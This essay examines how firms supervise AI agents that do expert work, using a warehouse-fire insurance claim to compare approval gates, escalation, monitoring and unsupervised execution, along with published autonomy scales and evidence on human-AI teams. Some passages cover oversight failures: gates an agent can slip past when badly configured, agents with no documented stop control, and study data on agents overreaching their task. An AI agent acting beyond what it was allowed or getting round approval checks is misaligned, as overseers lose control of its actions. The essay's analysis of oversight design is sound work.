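# Expert judgement and AI agents: models of collaboration and how firms decide how much to supervise

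## What expert judgement is and what changes when an agent can act

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and carries out several steps, using tools, towards a goal a person has set. Expert judgement is the work a person with training and experience does to get from the details of a case to a decision. Firms now hand some of that work to agents. The insurer Allianz explains in *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* that it runs seven agents on simple claims, for tasks from checking coverage to detecting fraud, and that a person makes the final decision on payment. Another firm might let the agents pay claims themselves. Which approach a firm should choose depends a good deal on the kind of decision and on whether anyone can correct a mistake afterwards.

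### Chatbots, workflows and agents

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two prominent ones. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the maker of Claude, uses a narrower definition, in which the language model itself must direct the steps and the use of tools. A script that pays every claim under £500 without anyone's help arguably meets OpenAI's definition, but it doesn't meet Anthropic's because a programmer fixed its steps in advance. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, also finds no consensus, but it describes agents as usually planning, deciding and acting with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal the user has defined.

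Agents are easy to confuse with two older kinds of system, chatbots and fixed workflows. A chatbot produces a single output in response to a query (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). A fixed workflow may have many steps and may call a language model at each one, but it follows what Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls "predefined code paths". This makes it predictable, and so the better choice for a well-defined task. An agent is worth its extra cost when nobody can predict how many steps the task will take. Real systems mix workflows and agents. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), on the use of agents in smaller companies, describes a single process that interprets a request, retrieves evidence, compares it with company records, drafts a reply and submits the reply for approval.

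The agent is different because it works in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* illustrates this with travel expenses. The agent transcribes the receipts and submits them, and the company's system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap. No programmer wrote a step for what the agent does next. It identifies the cap as missing information, asks whether it may look up the expense policy, and revises its plan based on what it finds.

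An agent's autonomy, meaning how freely it plans, is separate from what it can do. Its tools determine which actions it can take. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which cannot open someone's Google Drive unless the user has enabled a tool that can access it. An agent's autonomy depends on how people configure it. One claims agent may therefore be free to choose how it investigates but have no way to pay anyone, while another may have to follow a rigid procedure but be able to make payments from the firm's bank account.

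A chatbot's output has no effect on the outside world until a person acts on it. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells an adjuster (the person who investigates and settles a claim for the insurer) that a policy excludes fire. The customer isn't affected until the adjuster believes it and writes a letter. An agent with access to the letter system can send the letter itself, so the firm now has to build in and pay for the human review that happened automatically with a chatbot.

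An agent's early errors can also affect its later actions. In one of IMDA's examples, an agent managing a supply chain invents an inventory figure at an early step and later orders far too much stock because of it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reading the final output will not reliably catch such errors, and that nobody can list beforehand every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. They conclude that people must supervise agents while they run. A firm can also take tools away from the agent, which doesn't require anyone's attention.

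### A claim after a warehouse fire

Insurance Journal (2025), a trade magazine, gives a commercial-property claim as an example of what AI tools can already do. After a warehouse fire, they can analyse the adjuster's notes, inspection reports and public video to confirm when the fire happened and how bad it was. If the customer also claims for business interruption (income lost while the business could not trade), the tools can search regional news and records of power cuts for evidence that supports or undermines the amount claimed.

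Suppose the claim comes from a kitchenware wholesaler whose warehouse burned on a Sunday night. The wholesaler asks for £180,000 to repair the building, £90,000 for stock and £130,000 for lost income, a total of £400,000. Under the policy, the wholesaler pays the first £10,000 of any loss, known as the excess. The policy also requires the wholesaler to take "reasonable precautions" against fire, and an inspector has found that pallets stood about a metre from a forklift charger. The insurer's AI agent can read the file, investigate and value the loss. It can also pay the claim if the insurer gives it the tool to do so.

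An adjuster and an agent working on this claim both do three kinds of work. They apply known rules, estimate uncertain facts, and make judgement calls, which are decisions where the evidence allows more than one defensible answer.

| Step in the claim | Kind of step | What could show the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Was the policy in force, and does it cover fire? | Rule | The policy document |
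| What started the fire? | Estimate | Physical evidence, if enough survives |
| Did the wholesaler take reasonable precautions? | Judgement call | No observation; a court could rule on it |
| What will the repairs cost? | Estimate | The builder's final invoice |
| How much stock burned? | Estimate | Purchase and sales records |
| Should the insurer pay for the stock now or investigate the figure further? | Judgement call | Only in part: an investigation can test the figure, but not whether the delay was worth it |
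| How much income did the wholesaler lose? | Estimate | Indirect evidence only, such as earlier years' sales |
| What is the sum after the excess and the policy limits? | Rule | Arithmetic |

### Why the kind of step matters

A firm can measure how often an agent gets the first two kinds of step wrong, because it can check them. Someone can reread the policy, redo the sum, or compare the repair estimate with the invoice. Lost income is harder to check, since nobody can observe how the wholesaler would have traded without the fire. But there is still a correct figure, and more evidence brings the estimate closer to it.

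With judgement calls, by contrast, two competent adjusters may still disagree after seeing more evidence about the pallets (how many, how close, for how long), because they differ on how much care it is reasonable to expect of a small wholesaler. A court or an ombudsman can end the argument, but only by imposing a decision.

Economists have a way of stating the difference. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, treat AI as an improvement in prediction, and reserve the word "judgment" for the process of working out what the possible outcomes are worth. Their model has a safe action and a risky one whose payoff depends on how the world turns out. The stock claim has roughly this shape. Let *p* be the chance that the wholesaler inflated the figure, *L* the overpayment if so, and *D* the harm that three weeks' delay does to an honest trader. Paying at once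 costs *p* × *L* on average. Investigating costs (1 − *p*) × *D*, if one assumes that an investigation always exposes an inflated figure and costs nothing else. The insurer should therefore investigate when

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*).

Suppose the agent estimates *p* at 20% and *L* at £40,000. A manager who values the delay at £5,000 has a threshold of about 11% and investigates. Another manager thinks a small firm could lose its customers after three weeks without money, and so values the delay at £20,000, has a threshold of about 33%, and pays. The managers agree on every fact in the file. A better prediction of *p* would help both and might lead them to the same action, but it would not settle what the delay is worth.

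The insurer could write one of those figures into the agent's instructions, which would turn the judgement call into a rule. Firms often do this with claims manuals. The rule still depends on judgement, because somebody chose the £5,000, and that one choice applies to every wholesaler, including those for whom it is plainly wrong. In other cases, nobody manages to write the objective down. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a companion paper by the same economists, says that people exercise judgement precisely where they cannot describe the objective in code.

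Two recent studies, neither about insurance, suggest that clearer instructions or longer discussion may not resolve experts' disagreements on judgement calls. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts scored AI answers to mental-health questions. On the handling of boundaries, one expert gave 92% of the answers a score of 2, while another spread scores across 3, 4 and 5. The study attributes the gap to a difference of principle about what an AI system must disclaim, and concludes that further calibration probably would not close it unless one expert gave up a clinical philosophy. "There's no blood test for a good response," one of the experts said. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) similarly finds that experts evaluating business proposals applied different but reasonable standards. The mental-health study draws on a single panel and presents its result only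 as proof that such disagreement can exist, which seems the right weight to give it. That is enough to show that an agent's "error rate" on judgement calls may have no clear meaning beyond how often the agent departs from whichever expert the firm chose as its standard.

### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of human supervision place the person in, on or out of "the loop", the cycle in which a system observes, decides and acts. The terms have long been used in the debate on autonomous weapons. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) defines them for weapons: with a human in the loop, the weapon fires only on a human command; with a human on the loop, a person can override it; and with the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without human input.

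*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes people in the loop from people on the loop by their causal role, because the spatial metaphor is not much help in borderline cases. The process cannot produce a decision without the contribution of a person in the loop. A person on the loop can stop or change the result, but the process runs without them by default. A compulsory sign-off therefore counts as in the loop, even if it has become routine. Someone who has a period in which to veto an action is on the loop.

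You can tell which arrangement an insurer has by what happens when the adjuster is off sick. If the wholesaler's payment waits, the adjuster is in the loop. If it goes out at five o'clock because nobody stopped it, the adjuster is on the loop. If it goes out at once, as it would have even with the adjuster at work, the adjuster is out of the loop.

Baum and Laux also count as "on the loop" a person who reads the logs once a week and adjusts the system's settings. These adjustments can improve later payments but cannot stop those already made, whose execution was unsupervised in the sense that they took effect before anyone had reviewed them. One person can also hold several positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example, a car's driver must confirm each lane change, may override the choice of route, and has no time to intervene in emergency braking. An adjuster might likewise have to approve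 payments, have an hour to stop outgoing letters, and never see the agent's requests for documents. Most finer scales of autonomy rest on this distinction between actions that wait for a person and actions that do not.

How much the distinction matters depends on reversibility, meaning how completely and easily someone can undo an action's effects. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts drafting an email with sending it, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. IMDA adds that an action becomes harder to reverse once it triggers further obligations, as when an agent enters into a contract.

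In the warehouse claim, a note on the file is fully reversible. The insurer can demand a £390,000 payment back, but the wholesaler may already have spent it on a new roof. A wrongful refusal may be impossible to remedy six months later, because the wholesaler may have gone out of business, even though it looks like the easiest step to reverse because the insurer can simply decide to pay.

Most agent actions today are easier to undo than that. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of human-agent interactions, and only a tiny fraction of the actions had irreversible consequences, according to Digital Watch's report on the study, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. But software engineering dominated the sample, and programmers keep old versions of their code. The finding is therefore weak evidence about claims work,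 which ends in payments and letters to outsiders.

### Reasons for and against keeping an expert involved

Firms and their advisers give four main reasons for keeping an expert involved: better decisions, control, accountability and customers' trust. Insurance Journal credits AI with more speed and accuracy but holds that complex claims still need human judgement. For control, IMDA recommends that agents stop for human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Allianz says that skilled professionals must make the critical decisions on coverage and payouts when using its Insurance Copilot, a tool that advises claims handlers, and that the handler's final call maintains accountability. For its seven claims agents, Allianz cites customers' trust, along with fairness and empathy. These are statements of policy, and Allianz is describing its own products. They explain why a firm might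 want an expert involved but do not measure what the expert adds.

The most obvious objection to human review is its cost. Tomašev and colleagues note that tasks whose results are hard to verify need either a highly trusted delegate or expensive, labour-intensive oversight, so review tends to cost most where the work requires the most judgement. Agrawal and colleagues show in their companion paper that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them, because the improvement isn't worth a person's time.

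Delay matters legally as well as commercially. Under the UK's *Insurance Act 2015*, an insurer must pay the sums due within a reasonable time, which includes a reasonable time to investigate and assess the claim. *Late payment of insurance claims* (2016), the legislation that introduced the duty, lists the type of insurance and the size and complexity of the claim among the factors that may affect what is reasonable. Deciding how long the adjuster may spend on the pallets therefore also takes judgement. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that in Australia, where agents handle claims for spoiled food, the processing time for claims under AUD 500 fell from around seven days to less than one. People kept a role in that process, so the reduction does not show how much more time removing them would save.

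Continuous human oversight of every agent workflow also becomes impractical at scale, according to IMDA. In 2025, Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet-insurance claims without human handling.

The argument from consistency starts with evidence that experts judge identical cases differently. *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a study in which two of the three had an insurance company's staff judge identical cases. The median difference was 43% between claims adjusters' payouts and 55% between underwriters' prices, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). Senior executives in various industries, asked how much variation they expected in expert judgements, gave a median answer of 10%. In an interview for WBUR's *Cutting through the noise to explore human judgement* (2021), Kahneman defined noise as "unwanted variability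 in judgments that should be identical". Some of the variation between adjusters may come from judgement calls that each could defend, but a customer whose payout depends on which adjuster handles the claim still has grounds for complaint.

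## The arrangements between full human control and unsupervised execution

An insurer that wants to keep an adjuster involved must also decide what the adjuster does. The adjuster might work through the whole claim and ask the AI agent two questions, or might have until five o'clock to stop a payment the agent has decided on. Six arrangements cover most of the range between an adjuster working alone and an agent that nobody watches. They differ in who starts the work, who proposes the decision, who can stop it, and which decisions take effect without a person acting.

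| Arrangement | Who starts the work | Who proposes the decision | Who can stop it | What takes effect without a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The expert, one question at a time | The expert, with the agent's answers to hand | The expert, by ignoring the advice | Nothing |
| Drafter | The expert, by handing over the case | The agent, as a complete draft | The expert, by not signing | Nothing |
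| Executor behind approval gates | The expert, or an event such as a new claim | The agent | The approver, by refusing at a gate | Every step between the gates |
| Handler of routine cases | An event | The agent in routine cases, the expert in the rest | The expert, in escalated cases only | Whole routine cases |
| Monitored executor | An event | The agent | The person watching, if quick enough | Whatever nobody stops |
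| Unsupervised executor | An event | The agent | Nobody in the single case, though managers can switch the agent off | Everything |

An approval gate requires the agent to stop until a person agrees to the next step. In escalation, the agent passes a case to a person when a rule requires it or the agent is uncertain. Gates and monitoring are both forms of supervised execution, in which the agent acts but a person approves, watches or can stop its actions before their effects are final. An agent that settles routine cases itself is supervised only on the cases it escalates, so its handling of routine cases is unsupervised execution.

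### The warehouse claim under each arrangement

When the agent is an adviser, the adjuster opens the wholesaler's file and asks the agent how courts have interpreted "reasonable precautions" and whether a metre between pallets and a forklift charger is unusual. The agent answers, and the adjuster decides, writes to the wholesaler and pays. Nobody checks whether the £90,000 for stock matches the purchase records unless the adjuster thinks to ask.

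As drafter, the agent reads the whole file and writes a settlement letter offering £390,000, with reasons. The adjuster can rewrite any of it before signing. The agent has now compared the stock figure with the purchase records without being asked, but it has also decided what to leave out of the letter. The draft has no paragraph about the pallets for the adjuster to correct, so the adjuster has to remember the inspector's report unprompted.

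An agent behind approval gates starts when the claim form arrives. It asks the wholesaler for records, instructs a surveyor and updates the file, but it needs approval before accepting that the policy covers the fire and again before paying. The position of the gates matters a great deal because, if the only gate is on payment, the agent can accept the claim in writing before it asks for approval to pay, and a refusal then means going back on the insurer's word. Unlike a drafting agent, this one can make payments, and only the gate prevents it from paying unapproved claims, so a badly configured gate lets the agent pay without approval.

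Next, the insurer might let the agent settle any claim under £10,000 in which no policy condition is in dispute, and have it escalate everything else. The warehouse claim would go to the adjuster because of its size alone. But a smaller trader might have an £8,000 fire loss, with the same pallets beside the same kind of charger. Ordinary software can check the amount, but the agent has to notice the pallets to recognise that a policy condition is in dispute. If it misses them, it pays the claim, and nobody learns that there was a judgement call to make. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, lists sensitive data, irreversible operations and confidence below a threshold as typical triggers for escalation. A firm can write the first two as fixed rules, but the third depends on how well the agent estimates its own reliability.

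When the agent is a monitored executor, it values the loss, assumes the wholesaler reported its stock honestly, and queues £390,000 for release at five o'clock. The adjuster watches the queue and can hold the payment. This works only if the adjuster has enough time to read the file before the release and can stop one claim without stopping the others. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and found a way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of them. Four had no documented stop control although they ran autonomously, and on some business platforms the only option was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. On such a platform, the adjuster would have to freeze every customer's claim to recheck the wholesaler's stock.

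Lassiter and Bent point out that when someone interrupts an agent partway through a task, the resulting failure depends on the order of the agent's actions. Their example is a shop's agent that confirms a return, restocks the item and refunds the customer. If the claims agent sends its acceptance letter before it queues the payment, an adjuster who stops it between those two steps prevents the payment after the insurer has already promised it.

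Finally, the unsupervised executor pays the claim on Monday morning. People set its limits beforehand and may read its logs afterwards. For the warehouse claim to go through this way, a manager must have set the payment limit at £390,000 or more. That was the last human decision before the payment, and the manager had probably never heard of the wholesaler when making it.

A firm can use different arrangements for the same agent. *Externalization in LLM Agents* treats autonomy as a setting that the firm can adjust for each task and tool. Staufer and colleagues found that autonomy can also change between an agent's design and its use. On business platforms, a person typically builds the agent by hand, and the finished agent then runs with little or no human involvement whenever an email arrives or a database entry changes. In HubSpot's Breeze, one of their case studies, actions require approval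 by default, but agents with automatic triggers can run in the background without it.

### The scales behind the arrangements

Engineers graded levels of automation long before language models existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. For decisions and actions, the paper uses a ten-level scale that dates back to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 work on undersea vehicles. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores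 the person.

A single figure for "how automated" a claims process is would mislead, because the four functions can be automated to different degrees. In the gated version of the warehouse claim, the agent gathers and analyses nearly everything, while the adjuster makes the decision and releases the money. Automation, as Parasuraman and colleagues put it, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Here, the adjuster still has the right to decide, but now does so on the basis of whatever the agent collected.

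Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, built their scale around the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and they name five roles:

- An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may have no way to take over.
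- An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle, such as a missing password or an action that needs sign-off.
- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch that stops everything.

The approver comes fourth out of five, next to full autonomy, because the agent consults an approver only about actions that need approval. If an insurer requires approval only for the payment, the adjuster has no say in which surveyor to instruct or how much weight to give the pallets, and finds out about both decisions at the end.

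Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, wrote their scale for use inside a company, the oil firm ExxonMobil. Their allowed autonomy levels set out what the firm authorises an agent to do:

- **A1, "hands on":** a person calls the agent for one bounded task at a time.
- **A2, "instructions on":** the agent recommends and people do everything.
- **A3, "eyes on":** the agent carries out a workflow under supervision.
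- **A4, "mind on":** people set the goal and the constraints but no longer approve steps, even irreversible ones.
- **A5, "mind off":** people set policy, and the agent decides within it.

They expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

A3 is a wide category that includes actions a person approves, actions the firm can reverse, and unapproved actions with some way of limiting the damage. An agent that waits for a signature and an agent that acts at once but keeps a backup could arguably both be A3. The difference may not matter much for a database, but it matters a good deal for an insurer, because few of the actions that affect a claimant can be undone.

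In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft that includes claims adjudication among its use cases, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) sort agents into five tiers by what happens when they cannot continue. At T0 the agent only reads or suggests, and at T1 it assists with single actions that a person invokes. At T2 it carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every material action and sees exactly what the action will affect. At T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. At T4 nobody approves actions as they happen, software blocks anything outside set limits, and the system falls back to a tested safe state. They assign tiers by evidence rather than settings, so a T2 deployment whose reviewers approve by reflex counts as T3.

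The closest matches between these scales and the six arrangements are approximate:

| Arrangement | Parasuraman and colleagues, for deciding and acting | Feng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Levels 2–4 | Operator | A1–A2 | T0–T1 |
| Drafter | Level 4 | Collaborator | A2 | T0 |
| Executor behind approval gates | Level 5 | Approver | A3 | T2 |
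| Handler of routine cases | Level 7 or above in routine cases | Approver | A4 | T3 |
| Monitored executor | Level 6 | Between approver and observer | A3 | T3 |
| Unsupervised executor | Levels 7–10 | Observer | A4–A5 | T4 |

A level number means little without the name of its scale. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an A3 agent takes consequential actions on its own within set limits, which is nearly the opposite of the supervised A3 at ExxonMobil. In *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026), a level 2 agent prepares actions for a person to approve, while Feng and colleagues' level 2 agent shares the work with a collaborator. An insurer whose supplier offers "a level 3 agent" should ask what the agent can do without a person's approval.

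Nor does a higher level always carry more risk. Hsu and colleagues judge a fully autonomous agent that can only read files a lower risk, going by its actions alone, than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. They also argue that a well-built T4 system may be safer than a T3 system whose human fallback is unreliable. They offer no measurements for either comparison, but the first is hard to dispute: a mistake in reading costs little until somebody acts on it, and a wrong transfer is one click from being final. (Reading confidential files carries a risk of its own, which they record separately.)

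### Arrangements that look alike

Suppose the agent sends the wholesaler £390,000 and then messages the adjuster, "Payment made. Do you approve?" This message only gives notice, because a refusal would not reverse the payment. Notice is level 7 on the ten-level scale, two levels above approval. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), includes the ability to intervene in its definition of human oversight, and the adjuster cannot intervene in a payment that is already final. Notice still helps because the sooner the adjuster hears, the better the chance of recovering the money.

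Whether a message gives its recipient control depends on when the action's effect becomes final, not on how the message is worded. If the bank holds payments for an hour and the adjuster is notified within that hour, the adjuster can veto the payment. "Review after the action" is ambiguous for the same reason. *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes a common design in which the agent acts and then shows the result for inspection before it commits or continues. A reviewer can still reject a draft change to a database, but once a letter has been posted, the reviewer controls only what happens next. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, similarly warn that having a takeover button does not prove that control is effective.

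Firms can also mistake approval of a plan for approval of the result. On Monday the adjuster reads and approves the agent's plan to confirm cover, check the stock against purchase records, get a builder's estimate and pay what is due. On Wednesday the agent counts a £15,000 delivery twice because the supplier sent the same invoice twice. The plan was sound and the adjuster read it carefully, but the error came afterwards. Only a check after that point could catch it, and only if the adjuster sees the invoices behind the total. This is presumably why Hsu and colleagues require a T2 approver to see the specific resource that an action will affect.

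Approving the plan does catch a different kind of mistake from approving the payment. An adjuster who reads the plan may notice that it has no step for the inspector's report on the pallets. Someone checking the payment screen on Thursday would have little reason to think of the report if every figure were correct. So if a firm can require two approvals on a large claim, it does better to put one on the plan and one on the payment than both on the payment.

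Permission rules go further than plan approval because the person agrees to kinds of action before any case comes up. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared writing such rules with approving each action. Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach, meaning actions beyond what the task called for, than those who approved each action. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, and the confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. The result also may not apply to claims managers who draft a policy over several weeks, since the participants did not work that way. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that rules written beforehand protect better than decisions made during a task.

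A batch gate changes the decision in front of the person, though Hsu and colleagues list gates by single action, by checkpoint and by batch as if they were variants of one control. If the agent presents 60 claims at four o'clock and the adjuster approves them in twenty minutes, each claim gets twenty seconds, and the wholesaler's stock figure is one cell in a table. The adjuster may spot something that nobody would see case by case, such as the same repairer's name on eleven claims, but has almost no chance of catching the double-counted invoice. It also matters whether the adjuster can take one claim out of the batch. If the only choices are to approve or reject all 60, a doubt about the wholesaler has to be serious enough to justify delaying 59 other customers by a day.

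Feng and colleagues allow the "user" of an agent to be another AI agent, so under their framework, an insurer that has a second agent approve the first one's payments still has an approver. But no person has reviewed the payments, so the arrangement is still unsupervised execution. The second agent may well catch errors, and Hsu and colleagues list checks by an independent second model as a control separate from human approval gates.

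### Capability and permission

Feng and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both claim that how much a firm lets an agent do is a choice, separate from how much the agent can do. Feng and colleagues observe that even a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Zheng and colleagues compare this to employment, where a person fully able to do a task may still need approval first. *ARC* (2026), which concerns robots, gives the example of a machine that can run a warehouse by itself but is not therefore authorised to work by itself in a care home.

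*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) uses the word differently, defining an agent's autonomy as the most complex class of task it can complete reliably without help. A firm could measure autonomy in that sense but could not choose it. The disagreement is mostly about vocabulary, since a firm needs to know both what it could leave to the agent and what it has decided to leave. But the two are easy to confuse, and Feng and colleagues arguably do so. To find an agent's level, they propose to test it with no help and add human involvement until it passes. This measures how little help the agent needs, which is a fact about its capability. An agent that passes alone rates level 5, even if its owner built it to ask permission at every step, which would make its autonomy low by their own definition.

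There is some evidence that what agents are permitted to do differs from what they are capable of doing. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code, its programming agent, nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary on a forum of the investment professionals' body CFA UK. The rise was smooth, with no jump when new models came out, and Anthropic takes this to suggest that the models could already handle more autonomy than they exercised. Better models and longer tasks may each explain part of the increase, but a steady rise between releases would be expected if users were giving the agent more permission.

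Zheng and colleagues turn the distinction into a procedure. A firm first rates the agent's capability from C1 to C5. The rating caps the autonomy the firm may consider, so a C3 agent can have A3 at most. The firm then looks for a level at or below the cap at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the firm should redesign the application before deploying it. Whatever level the procedure allows, an agent should not have more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to be accountable for. Accountability means having to explain a decision, correct it and bear its consequences. An insurer that would answer the wholesaler's complaint with "the system made an error" has not accepted that accountability, so its agent should not make payments unsupervised.

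The rule is useful as a question to put to managers before deployment, but it is weaker as a measure because Zheng and colleagues give no way to tell how much accountability a firm has accepted apart from what its managers say. A reckless firm could accept a great deal of accountability on paper. The safeguard against this in their procedure is a separate question about risk, for which they rely on ExxonMobil's existing questionnaires.

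Zheng and colleagues describe two agents that ExxonMobil allows to do less than they can. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and complete the whole job, which makes it C4, but it runs at A3, with a person approving consequential repairs. An unchecked repair can corrupt other data downstream. The other agent helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks at A3, but the firm keeps it at A2, as an adviser. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and an engineer cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. These cases show that a large firm can restrict capable agents and still find them worth using. They don't show whether ExxonMobil chose the right levels, because Zheng and colleagues report neither the errors avoided nor the hours spent.

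The cap on autonomy is harder to defend than the freedom to stay below it. In Zheng and colleagues' table, a pattern-recognition model that cannot plan has capability level C1 and may have autonomy no higher than A1. But Hsu and colleagues' example of a T4 system is card-fraud screening, in which a model approves or declines a payment in milliseconds, within preset rules. Such a model must be reliable at one narrow decision but does not need to plan. Zheng and colleagues also concede that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a tight scope, which fits poorly with a fixed cap. A more defensible rule is that an agent must be competent at a particular task before it does that task alone, and general capability is neither necessary nor enough.

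An insurer can sensibly restrict what a very capable agent may do on the warehouse claim, and it may lose little by doing so. Of the four functions described by Parasuraman and colleagues, gathering and analysing information account for most of what the agent adds to this claim: reading every invoice, comparing the income claim with earlier years, and noticing that the builder's estimate includes a new loading bay. The insurer gets all of that from a drafter that cannot send letters or make payments, and this restriction mainly slows the work. It gets much less from an adviser that answers only the questions an adjuster thinks to ask, because limiting what the agent may look into wastes its capability.

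Gates do add delay, however. If the agent finishes the file in an hour but each of two gates holds it in the adjuster's queue for one working day, the claim takes two days longer, although the adjuster may spend only half an hour reading. Two days adds little to the three weeks that an investigation of the stock would take, but it could be most of the wait for a trader who needs £300 to replace the contents of a failed freezer. In card-fraud screening, a gate would defeat the purpose because the customer is standing at the till.

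A low level of autonomy can also reduce accuracy. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that in some tasks a user's intervention produces a worse result than the agent would have reached alone, such as when the information is too complex for the user to follow. If an adjuster overrides a correct estimate of lost income, based on five years of sales data, because it "looks high", the settlement is worse and the wholesaler waits longer for it.

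## Whether an expert with AI decides better than either alone

An adjuster can make a settlement worse by overriding a sound estimate or better by spotting a double-counted invoice. Researchers have run several hundred experiments that bear on which happens more often. Most compared people who had AI with people who did not, which helps an insurer decide whether to buy an AI agent for its adjusters. Far fewer compared people using AI with AI working alone, which is the comparison an insurer needs to decide whether it still needs the adjusters.

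### Augmentation and synergy

Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone, and synergy means that they do better together than either the person or the AI alone. Suppose the insurer takes 1,000 closed claims in which an investigation established whether the customer had inflated the stock figure. Adjusters answer that yes-or-no question from the original files and get 80% right. With the agent's answers in front of them, they get 85% right. This is augmentation, and a supplier could truthfully advertise it as a benefit of AI. But if the agent alone gets 90%, the adjusters made its answers worse, and the insurer would find this out only if it also tested the agent alone.

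Sometimes a firm only needs to know about augmentation, meaning whether an expert does better with AI than without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, note that augmentation can be a useful measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial of software that flags suspicious tissue during colonoscopy. The software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. How it would have done without a doctor hardly matters, because a doctor has to hold the instrument. For insurance claims, the AI's performance on its own does matter, because an agent with access to the payment system can settle a claim without an adjuster.

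### What the experiments show on average

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) provides the largest collection of evidence. It is a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many experiments) of people working with generative AI, and AI agents did nearly all the work. The researchers set the inclusion criteria beforehand. An experiment had to appear in a peer-reviewed, English-language publication and measure numerically how well people did a task with and without generative AI. The agents started with 1,759 records and followed citations in both directions until they had 15,495. They screened the abstracts, which left 2,403 papers, then assessed the full texts and kept 420. An agent then extracted 1,955 effect sizes, one for each combination of experiment, condition and outcome. The system repeats the process on a schedule, and the published results are those of 26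 October 2026.

Effect sizes here are Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, so experiments scored in minutes can be compared with those scored in correct answers. People with AI outperformed people alone by *g* = 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.61. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

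Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came with a measurement of the AI alone. The rest, more than nine-tenths of the total, cannot be used to test for synergy, where the pair beats both the human alone and the AI alone. In the 171, the pair did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). On average, then, the experiments show augmentation, where the pair beats the human alone, but the opposite of synergy.

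The loss appears fairly robust. Removing eight outlying experiments shrank it to −0.20, but it stayed statistically significant. The gain over people alone is a little less certain, because smaller experiments reported larger effects, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. But a standard correction for missing studies added none.

The agents' own mistakes are another possible weakness. A checking agent, built on a different company's model, reviewed 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full texts, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. However, the researchers warn that models from different companies may make similar errors. They also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, but describe this as a sanity check.

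The average of −0.35 is a poor prediction for any particular firm, because over 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance, and the experiments cover outcomes from speed to creative quality. The experiments also need a measurable outcome, so this evidence covers estimates much better than judgement calls.

### Which tasks and designs do better

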